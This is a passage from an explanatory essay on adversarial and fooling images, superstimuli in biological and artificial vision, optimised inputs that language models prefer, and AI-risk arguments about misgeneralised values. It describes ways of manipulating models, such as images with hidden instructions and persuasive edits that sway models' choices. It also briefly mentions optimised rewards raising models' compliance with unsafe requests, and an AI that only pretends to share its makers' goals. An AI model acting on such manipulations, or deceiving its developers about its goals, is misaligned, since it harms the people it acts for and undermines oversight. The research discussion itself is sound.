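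Still, the comparison with Fort and Whitaker's method favours premise 3. When Salvatore and colleagues searched from static, they didn't add layers, shifts or noise to make the result look natural. The search was as simple as for ordinary networks, and the pictures improved because the training had changed. Much of the fault with ordinary networks' pictures therefore lay in what the networks had learned.

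Adversarial training hasn't removed superstimuli, though. Robust networks assigned higher confidence to the optimised horses than to most photographs of horses. The highest-scoring images now look more like the superstimuli found in animals, where an exaggerated version of a real cue gets a stronger response than the original. Given peak shift, we would expect this from any system that learns to tell classes apart, and nothing in the min-max formula prevents it.

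### Drawing a picture instead of maximising a score

Image generators also learn from examples, yet people who ask for a bedroom get a picture of one. The main reason is that generators sample. A generator learns roughly how probable each picture is, given a caption, and then draws one at random in proportion to its probability instead of searching for the most probable picture.

A model's most probable picture can look very different from the pictures it typically produces. Suppose a model has learned that each of a picture's 150,528 values varies independently around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most probable picture is plain grey, but a picture drawn from the model is full of static and lies about 39 units from plain grey (0.1 × √150,528). The model would almost never produce its most probable picture. Ari Holtzman and colleagues found a similar effect in text in 2019.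 Searching for a language model's most probable continuation of a passage tends to produce repetition, while sampling gives more natural text.

Sampling also exposes fewer of a model's mistakes than searching for the highest score does. If many equally good pictures have scores with random errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then a picture chosen at random has an average error of 0. The average error is about 1.5 for the highest-scoring of 10 pictures and about 4.9 for the highest-scoring of a million. A longer search finds larger errors even though the distribution of errors is the same. Katja Grace's observation that generators draw realistic faces is therefore evidence about what they produce by sampling, but it doesn't show what a search for the highest score would find.

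Many generators already do something in between. Their users can set a guidance strength w, which changes the distribution that the generator draws from to approximately

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Here p(x) is how probable the picture is in general, and p(c | x) is how well it fits the caption c. At w = 1 this is ordinary sampling for the caption. As w rises, fit with the caption counts for more relative to the picture's general probability. Moderate guidance usually makes pictures match their captions better. But Google's Imagen team reported in 2022 that strong guidance produced oversaturated, unnatural pictures, partly because it pushed pixel values outside the valid range.

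The same learned model can thus give good results when a system samples from it and bad ones when a system maximises it. The concept is still partly at fault, because the search can only find errors that are already there, and robust networks show that better training removes some of them. But the damage depends on how hard the system searches, so premise 3 can be true of a concept that is still good enough for many uses.

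## Whether human and animal vision can be fooled the same way

People also learn most of their concepts from examples, and those concepts usually work well. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on whether adversarial examples and fooling images exist for human vision too. If they don't, a concept can be learned without being vulnerable to them.

In earlier experiments, researchers showed people images made to fool networks. More recently, they have tried to design images that target the brain itself, using a network as a model of it. The newer images have much stronger effects, but it is less clear that the people who see them are making a mistake.

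### Altered photographs at a glance

A change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore altered photographs to fool ten ImageNet networks and then tested them on people. They blurred the outer parts of each network's input, as the eye does, so that the changes would not depend on details people can't see. They used three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage) and designed each change to produce the wrong answer within a pair, such as "dog" for a cat. The changes were visible because they shifted pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 steps, compared with less than one step in the panda picture.

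The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a fifth of a second of high-contrast random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. They made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Any added noise might make pictures harder to recognise, so the researchers also tried flipping each change upside down before adding it. The flipped changes had nearly the same statistics but altered two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. People did worse with the upright changes than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and marginal for spiders and snakes.

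In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, and have to pick "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs, they more often than not chose the answer the image was altered towards, which noise alone would not explain.

People share some of the networks' sensitivities, but the effect on people is small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, whereas networks misclassify adversarial images with high confidence.

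The brief exposure caused some mistakes even on the original photographs, which made a small effect easier to detect. It also left little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones, which these networks can't do. With unlimited time, people generally gave the altered photographs their original labels. In a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that subtle changes can sway people's judgements too.

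### Guessing the network's label

People may be able to tell what a network would call a fooling image, even though the image looks meaningless. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising names and asked them to guess the names. They ran eight experiments online with a total of 1,800 participants. In one experiment, they did not mention the machine and just asked "What is this?"

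| Pictures | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
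| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which is high in every row. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the same data, and it is much less impressive.

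The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the network about once, so two matches put a person above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. If everyone guessed at random, 26% would match the network at least twice and 37% exactly once, so about 45% would count as agreeing with it. None of the 335 actual participants matched the network on even half of the pictures.

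Average agreement was still above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues to rule out labels. One image that the network labels a volcano contains a bright orange curve, which rules out most random alternatives. They therefore offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which all suit an orange curve. When 100 people chose labels for ten images with rivals of this kind, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time; guessing would give 25%. Another 100 people, given random alternatives for the same images, agreed 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even though the rivals were among its 1,000 options.

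This comparison is a little unfair to people. A search had adjusted each image until the network scored one label above the other 999, while the researchers chose rival labels that people might think fit the image just as well as the network's label.

The choice of images also matters. For the same ten labels, agreement was well above 25% with the most representative fooling images and below 25% with the least representative. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static, and participants picking the right image out of three did no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone got a better result with static, but they used eight of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images, which on close inspection often have a small object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues also found 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks into giving the same label, but people choosing among rival labels picked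 that label slightly less often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people miss some changes, such as the one to the panda, because of the limits of their eyes and not because of their concepts. That is surely right about the panda, but networks also misclassify objects after changes in colour or pose that people can see clearly.

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Many fooling images contain cues that let people narrow down the possible labels, though rarely to one. Even if people always chose the classifier's label, that would not show that the images fool them, because someone who matches static with "robin" doesn't believe it contains a robin. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction that a classifier can't make if it has to pick a label.

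### Images designed for a monkey's neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, designed image changes to alter the responses of particular neurons instead. They recorded from 21 sites, each covering a few neurons, in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict each site's response and used the network's pixel gradient to alter photographs. The monkey saw each photograph for 100 milliseconds. After each session, the researchers refitted the network to the new recordings and designed better changes for the next day. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

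They measured how sensitive a site is to changes of length ε by

$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\right]$$

Here r(x) is the site's response to a photograph x, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means the worst change moves the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by σ makes a neuron's firing comparable with the output of a network's unit.

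Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than those sites.

Small changes to an image could also override a site's usual pattern of responses. One site responded least to photographs of dogs, but a change of 2.5 units in the 2-norm raised its response to a dog to the level of the category it normally responded to most. The average across 17 sites was 4.0 units. For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7 units. When 50 people tried to detect changes of 1 unit, they were right 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

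The sites averaged 310 spikes a second for photographs altered by 10 units, compared with 216 for photographs from the categories they responded to most strongly. Guo and colleagues call the altered photographs "superstimuli". Most did not look like anything from those categories, so they are more like the images that fool networks than like the slight exaggerations of peak shift.

However, 216 is an average over a category, and the best photograph in that category may have drawn a much stronger response. Xiao and Kreiman's test of network units was stricter because it used the best single photograph.

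A site's response is also not the same as what the monkey sees. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why vision seems robust even though its neurons are easy to disturb. Many neurons together may correct the errors of individual neurons, or recognition may be less robust than people think. Later work on monkeys, such as *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), has studied groups of neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used networks fitted to existing human brain scans. Most of its analyses used changes too small for people to see, because nobody yet knows how targeted changes affect the brain's own responses.

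### Changing what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether people are easier to fool than anyone had noticed. They used networks with different amounts of adversarial training, and no data from people, to alter photographs of animals. Each of the 119 participants, recruited online, saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern before or after it, and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

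The researchers concentrated on changes of up to 30 units because random noise of that size hardly affects people. According to the supplement to the paper's later version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people mislabelled 11.6% of the unaltered photographs and 13.4% of those with 30 units of random noise.

Changes designed with an ordinary network also had very little effect. But when 30-unit changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Changes aimed at a particular animal led people to name it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Moving photographs the same distance towards a real photograph of the target animal had no effect. Elsayed and colleagues' changes were larger, at about 49 units for an AlexNet-sized picture, but had much less effect, so the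 choice of network used to design the changes seems to matter more than their size.

With changes of 20 units, people's answers were about as disrupted after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200, so the effect did not depend on a quick glance.

It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could say they did, because viewers with unlimited time still saw the original animal. They warned that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than what people see. Guo and colleagues also note that above about 20 units it is easy to mislead people by pasting another object into the picture. If nearly everyone who looks at an altered photo of a dog sees a crab, the network may just have drawn a crab with little change to the picture. But the camera photographed a real dog, so anyone who wanted to know what was there would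 get the wrong answer.

In either case, the results don't show that the altered pictures are superstimuli. People gave the target label to 60% of them but the correct label to about 88% of ordinary photographs, so people are more likely to say "crab" when they see a real crab than when they see an altered dog.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, which is closer to how others make fooling images. People chose the target animal 70% of the time, but they had to choose one of nine animals, and the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. A person could therefore choose "crab" as the closest match without mistaking the image for a crab.

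### Nobody can take a person's gradient

A computer can calculate all 150,528 slopes of a network's pixel gradient in a fraction of a second, but nobody can do this for a person. Testing a person by brightening one pixel value at a time would take more than 80 hours at two seconds a trial, and no single pixel would change the person's answer. The person would also get tired and learn from the pictures, while a network's weights stay fixed.

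People's tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of how they would cope with a change designed to fool them. If a response is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, random noise of 30 units is only about as severe a test as a designed change of 0.08 units.

Researchers instead use the gradient of a network that resembles the brain, so the effects they find are lower bounds. If Gaziv and colleagues had used only ordinary networks as guides, they would have concluded that people were almost immune. When a robust network was the guide, people still needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same disruption. People may be more robust, or one robust network may just be a better guide to another than to a brain.

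For the same reason, the failure to find static that people confidently mistake for a lion is only weak evidence that none exists. The answer can also depend on how adversarial examples are defined. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if they have to be changes people can't perceive, then by definition none can fool a person.

A recent experiment shows how much it matters which system the search can target. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in pairs, searching for images that one network in the pair labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". An image generator produced the candidates, so the results contained object-like forms instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 images got ten judgements.

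People mostly agreed with one another, matching the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. These four figures had to average about 50%, because whenever two networks disagree over two labels, a person's answer matches exactly one of them. But the researchers' simulations suggest that a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86%, which would have lowered the other networks' scores.

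The same four networks did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on images designed to make the other networks disagree. Being a target therefore lowered a network's score by something like 15 to 20 percentage points. No search has targeted a person in this way, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that each person may have their own hidden weaknesses. Another 17 robust networks that were not targets matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is better evidence of a real difference between networks and people, although the images still came from searches that targeted similar networks, not people.

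The most important evidence for premise 3 comes from the monkey's neurons and Gaziv and colleagues' participants. Biological vision responds strongly to some small, carefully designed changes, so sensitivity to them does not by itself make a learned concept useless. There is much less evidence that people share the networks' tendency to identify objects in static.

### Whether more human-like networks are harder to fool

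If human vision is robust because of how it works, networks that resemble it should be harder to fool. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this on 144 networks. Each network was scored on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a collection that compares networks with recordings from visual cortex and with human behaviour, and measures their accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked the networks with changes of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step out of 255.

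Networks' average similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour explained little of the variation in their robustness. For the smallest image changes, similarity to brain recordings accounted for 9% of the variation and similarity to human behaviour for 6%. For the largest changes, the figures were 3% and 0%, and neither was statistically significant.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better. Networks that processed texture more as the visual cortex does, or that relied more on an object's shape than on its texture, tended to be harder to fool. Networks that could still recognise objects without their overall structure tended to be easier to fool. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that networks learn the parts of an object better than their arrangement. But with 105 tests and three sizes of change, some correlations will arise by chance. Some of the networks had also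 been adversarially trained, which could affect both their robustness and how they use texture.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would alter the label given by each of 283 networks. They compared each change with a map of the parts of the photograph that people find most useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks were harder to fool, requiring larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but those changes overlapped less with the parts that people use (−0.53). Each search took only three gradient steps, so stronger attacks would probably succeed with smaller changes.

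Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to base their answers on the same parts of a picture as people do, by penalising differences between the networks' pixel gradients and the human maps. A ResNet-50 trained this way could be fooled by a change about 60% as large as an adversarially trained one required, but it was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs. The changes that fooled it were also concentrated on features people rely on, such as a monkey's face, rather than on the background. The researchers expect such changes to affect people too, which would make them less useful for attacks, but they did not show the altered pictures to anyone.

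## Images optimised to be preferred

Premise 4 is that learned preferences share the fault of learned concepts. Testing it requires systems that choose, because classifiers only recognise things, meaning they sort them into the right kinds. Recognising something is different from valuing it, which means favouring it when there is a choice. For example, a gardener can recognise a slug without wanting one.

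Language models choose in at least a thin sense, because they answer when asked which of two things they prefer. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues used such answers to measure what models prefer and then to search for inputs they prefer above everything else. Some of the inputs they found look like static.

### Fitting a scale to forced choices

To compare two conversations, the researchers gave a model both transcripts, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which of these "experiences" had made it happier or less sad. The model could answer only "A" or "B". *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's assessment of this kind of evidence, reports that they collected answers about conversations, images and audio clips from 56 models.

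The next step turns thousands of these answers into one score per option. Ren and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 1, the prediction drops to 76%. A computer looks for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the recorded choices.

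The scores are meaningful only if the choices are coherent. If a model always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores would fit its choices. The scores fitted reasonably well, and better for larger models. For twelve models with public weights, the scores predicted 84.6% of the choices, and a simple readout of the models' internal activity predicted 82.9%.

Choices determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every mean would not change the probability of any choice. The researchers used a separate technique to set the zero point between good and bad experiences. On this scale, conversations in which a user shares good personal news scored +2.30, coding scored +0.70 and tedious tasks scored −0.33. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, scored lowest at −1.63.

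### Searching for the top of the scale

Ren and colleagues then made the measurement into a target. For images, they started from random noise, 256 pixels square, and followed the pixel gradient towards whatever a model would choose in a forced comparison. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the study, describes the search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that takes pictures as well as text. The image's score began at about −2, overtook the best natural image at about step 75 of 500, and levelled off near +4.5. (Each model has its own scale, so this figure isn't comparable with the scores for conversations.)

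People see only noise in the finished images, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

For texts, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wording that a model favoured in hypothetical comparisons. They also optimised "soft prompts", lists of numbers that go into a model in place of words. They call all these inputs "euphorics". Reversing the search produced "dysphorics", which models rank lowest.

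### Effects beyond the forced choice

The search used only answers of "A" or "B", but other measures also changed. According to the walk-through, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and a score for the sentiment of their open-ended answers rose by 0.48. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that the images also made a model less likely to end a conversation when it could. The reversed images had the opposite effect on tone, and one model, when asked about the future, answered only "grim".

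The experiment on repeated choices comes closest to the tests that put a dummy egg and a real one beside a nest. A model had four options that looked alike, each leading to a different kind of image: optimised images, good natural images, poor natural images or images optimised to be disliked. After trying each option once, the model chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. The three models tested, all from the Qwen family, chose the optimised images 61%, 82% and 78% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

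In a direct comparison, the optimised image gets a stronger response than the natural one, which meets the third condition for a superstimulus. The first condition is harder to check because nobody specified what a language model's preferences among pictures are for, whereas people chose the label "lion" and know what it is for. Still, the model's preferences are unlikely to be for noise.

The images hardly changed the models' scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and programming, which suggests that a general breakdown in the models' processing doesn't explain these results.

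The images also had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. This makes them more like Borji's noise images and Nakkiran's adversarial bugs than the useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. So they probably exploit something particular to each model's weights rather than a pattern that is actually associated with pleasant things.

### Whether static outranked a cure for cancer

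Some accounts of the study say that models preferred such inputs to enormous benefits for humanity. The researchers confirm this for the texts. Ren and colleagues write that models chose an optimised text over saving a human life, though only "in contrived settings", and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* says that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

The evidence for the images is a joint ranking of 30 images and 644 short texts. The walk-through reports that the optimised images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The images optimised to be disliked ranked below 99% of the texts, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth. However, Williams writes that the study did not test preferences between different media. That remark may concern only the comparisons of past experiences, which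 kept conversations, images and audio separate, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

If the ranking is right, the model preferred the static to nearly everything else on the scale, which is enough for the argument. But this doesn't show that a model would give up a cure for cancer to look at static, because the model compared a picture with a sentence about a cure, and no cure depended on the answer. Similarly, someone can enjoy a film more than a headline about a new vaccine without thinking that the film matters more.

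### Pleasant texts and meaningless images

One of the optimised texts describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, then keeps adding words such as "safe", "loved" and "content". Its high score is easy to understand because, like the striped rod that gull chicks peck at, it combines cues that each work separately and leaves out whatever would normally come between them. From the texts alone, people would probably have concluded that the models' preferences were sentimental but reasonable, whereas the optimised images look like the static that networks label as lions.

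The difference seems to come more from the search method than from the medium. theposthumanist notes in *When Will Enough Be Enough?* that the idyllic texts came from a search with a "feasibility constraint", which required them to describe something that could plausibly happen. Without that constraint, the highest-scoring texts didn't look human at all. The image search had no similar constraint to keep its results close to photographs. Fort and Whitaker's searches of CLIP likewise produced recognisable scenes only when the method favoured natural-looking pictures.

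The bare feet and the tea also suggest that the preference came from human writing. A language model has no body, so it can only have learned there that grass feels pleasant. Its ranking may therefore be closer to a summary of what people call good than to a liking of its own.

The models' descriptions of the images suggest that the fault may instead lie in recognition. If a model mistakes static for kittens and babies, its preference may be working normally. Premise 4 would then need no separate flaw in preferences, because any preference that depends on a learned concept will go wrong wherever the concept does, much as a person who likes mushrooms can be poisoned by misidentifying one. Misidentification alone, however, would make the static about as attractive as a photograph of kittens, but the static scored higher than the best natural image. One possible reason is that the model sees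 many pleasant things in the static at once. A single description listed kittens, pandas, peacocks, hearts and smiley faces. This is similar to how repeated elements raised AlexNet's confidence in patterned images.

### Better photographs of the same thing

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether showing a system only ordinary photographs would protect it. The researchers gave vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, choices that people are starting to delegate: which product to buy, which house to consider, which job candidate to pick and which hotel to book. Each task had 100 pictures. An image-editing model could change features such as the lighting, background or framing, but had to leave the product, house, person or room recognisably the same.

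The search changed the editing instructions, not individual pixels. In the researchers' own version, a panel of AI judges compares two edits of the same picture in both orders, and a vote counts only if it is the same both times. A language model then uses the judges' comments to write several new instructions for the losing edit, and the best of the resulting pictures becomes the next challenger. The process stops when the votes split about evenly.

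Cherep and colleagues assume that each picture has a hidden utility, and that the probability of choosing one picture over another is the softmax of their utilities. Two pictures with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a picture whose utility is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. For a buyer who only wants a chair, an edit to the picture that doesn't change the chair shouldn't change the picture's utility.

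The edits still shifted the choices of nine leading models by a statistically significant amount. Asking the editing model to make a picture more appealing had an effect on its own, and the search increased it. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers made the pictures' backgrounds and other surroundings more alike before the models chose.

The edited pictures also swayed people in online experiments with 154 participants. They are much more like the widowbird's lengthened tail than like static, because they strengthen cues that both people and models respond to. The error is also less clear-cut, because a tidy, well-lit room is some evidence about a hotel's quality, even though a sunlit background is no evidence about a chair's. The models were choosing on a customer's behalf, under an instruction such as "choose the better product". The experiment therefore tests their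 judgement of what someone else should have, which may be the more important kind of preference for an AI that acts for people.

### A preference or a way of answering

A fitted scale summarises a model's choices, whatever produces them. Williams argues that Ren and colleagues' scores could reflect something other than pleasure, such as a desire, a judgement that one outcome is better than another, or a belief about how the character the model is playing would feel. Similarly, the philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that a model might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel in that situation.

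Training is an obvious source of such a performance. Developers reward answers that people find emotionally appropriate, so a model may have learned to sound distressed by jailbreaks. Ren replied that models also show traits that laboratories probably never trained into them, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. This reply is fairly weak, because human writing is full of impatience and a model could pick up that trait by imitation without anyone intending it.

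The better reply is that the measures agree. If self-reports, tone and choices were separate habits, optimising for one should not change the others, so Ren and colleagues take the joint shift as evidence that they all reflect one underlying property. Across 42 models, self-ratings and forced choices correlated at 0.47 on average, and more strongly in more capable models. But an image could also shift the measures together by acting as an instruction. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made images containing hidden instructions that control the sentiment of a model's answers. An image that worked like the instruction "be delighted" would raise self-ratings and make the model's language more cheerful, whether or not the model preferred anything.

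Behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss, but the results are mixed. Ren and colleagues gave models a command that ends the conversation, and models used it more in conversations with low scores, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model might also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate, and might report being sad about it for the same reason.

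*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake. Blind judges compared the results with work the same models did for outcomes they ranked low. The work for favoured outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Whatever the scale measures, it did not make these models try harder. (People don't always work harder for what they prefer either, but one would expect some effect across 28 attempts.)

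Experiments that change a model's internal activity give some support to the other side. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in one model's internal activity that tracks its preferences between tasks. Pushing the activity along that direction made the model choose tasks it would not otherwise have chosen. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model, and removing the direction from the first model left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism.

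Williams also objects that Ren and colleagues never tested whether models act to get more of what they supposedly like. The repeated choices look like such a test. They don't settle whether the model liked the images or merely judged them best, but premise 4 doesn't depend on this, because a system that reliably picks what it judges best will pick the static whether or not it likes it. The result on incentives is a more serious limit, because it suggests that the scale may predict a model's picks without determining much else the model does.

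### Optimising a measure until it fails

A measure that normally tracks something well can stop tracking it once somebody optimises for the measure. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* describes how this could happen to measures of welfare. An intervention might make a model's answers positive while its written reasoning stays negative, or while its confidence and other behaviour don't change. This would suggest that the model had only stopped expressing a bad state.

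Ren and colleagues' images also shifted measures that the search had not targeted, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. However, those measures all came from the same model given the same image, so they are not fully independent.

The objection matters mainly to anyone who wants to use the images to make AIs better off. If the images are superstimuli, we should expect them to break the measure. A chick's pecking is a good sign that it has found its parent until somebody offers it a striped rod. Likewise, a model's choices may be a good sign of what is valuable until somebody optimises an image to be chosen.

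The argument also does not depend on the model feeling anything, because Premise 4 concerns what a system chooses, and an unconscious system can make bad choices. Ren and colleagues use "functional wellbeing" to mean behaving as though some experiences are good for the system and others bad, and they say that today's systems are "not necessarily conscious".

### Preferences and care for people

A high score on the wellbeing scale doesn't show that an AI cares about people. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34, lower than helping with fraud (−1.13) and not far above jailbreaks. An AI that set out to maximise its score would therefore avoid people in trouble, whom a caring AI would want to help. People can find it miserable to visit a sick friend and still go because they care how the friend is doing.

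One measure in the study is closer to care. The model's score falls with the intensity of the pain users describe and rises when they describe joy. Ren and colleagues call this a form of emotional empathy. *Deconstruct* (2026), a machine-generated critique of the study, quotes their warning that simply maximising an AI's positivity could produce "psychopathic" systems that respond cheerfully to suffering. The optimised images may be a small step in that direction, since they raised the share of test conversations without a clearly negative score from 79.3% to 96.3%. If the conversations that changed included people in distress, the images were masking the model's response to them.

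The images had less influence on what the models would do for people. When the researchers offered them as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance rose by no more than about 10 percentage points, and usually by less than 5. The walk-through attributes this to safety training, which still outweighs the preference for the images in current models.

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Cherep and colleagues looked for an input that a model would treat as a person to be helped. A direct test would start with a model that gives something up to help people, for example by accepting a worse score on its own task. It would then search for the input the model helps most and check whether that input is a human being.

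## Whether an AI's care for humans would misfire this way

Premise 5 is that an AI acting on a flawed preference would find and choose inputs that exploit the flaw. Writers on AI risk, who used a smile as one of their first examples, were arguing about this before anyone had made a fooling image.

### Tiny smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more complex machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it.

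Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the AI would easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person, but its concept of a smile would still have to include or exclude the smiley face. If the training pictures show only smiles, frowns, cats and boats, both versions of the concept fit the labels perfectly. The correct version is the one people wanted, but the AI will learn whichever one its way of generalising produces.

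An enormous number of concepts usually fit the labelled examples. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures with four pixels, each black or white, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting them still fit. Yudkowsky's own example is black-and-white pictures 256 pixels square, for which no realistic number of labels would narrow the choice very far. Which concept the learner ends up with then depends almost entirely on its built-in bias toward some concepts over others.

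Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about a network that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified all 100 test photographs correctly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The tiny smiles don't have to be superstimuli. An AI could respond much more weakly to each one than to a real smile and still prefer making them, because each takes so little matter. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a smiley face takes a million atoms, one body's worth of matter makes 7 × 10²¹ of them. An AI that adds up its successes would prefer the smiley faces even if each counted for only a billionth of a real smile. So premise 5 doesn't require the stronger response that defines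 a superstimulus, provided that the AI values quantity and its concept gives the easily made object some weight.

Yudkowsky also imagines an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Its makers wanted people to be happy but told it to value smiles, and a classifier that nobody could fool would not have corrected that wrong goal.

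### Faces that keep their noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks modern machine learning has made one old worry less likely to come true. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. An AI with no sense of boredom, for example, might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, much as a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples tends to make small errors instead. Grace suggests that if an AI learned someone's values as well as generators have learned faces, it might carry them out better than that person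 does.

The match wouldn't have to be perfect either. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than having a different human in charge. Grace expects the remaining error to shrink as the training data grows, except in an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals, because its real goals could be anything.

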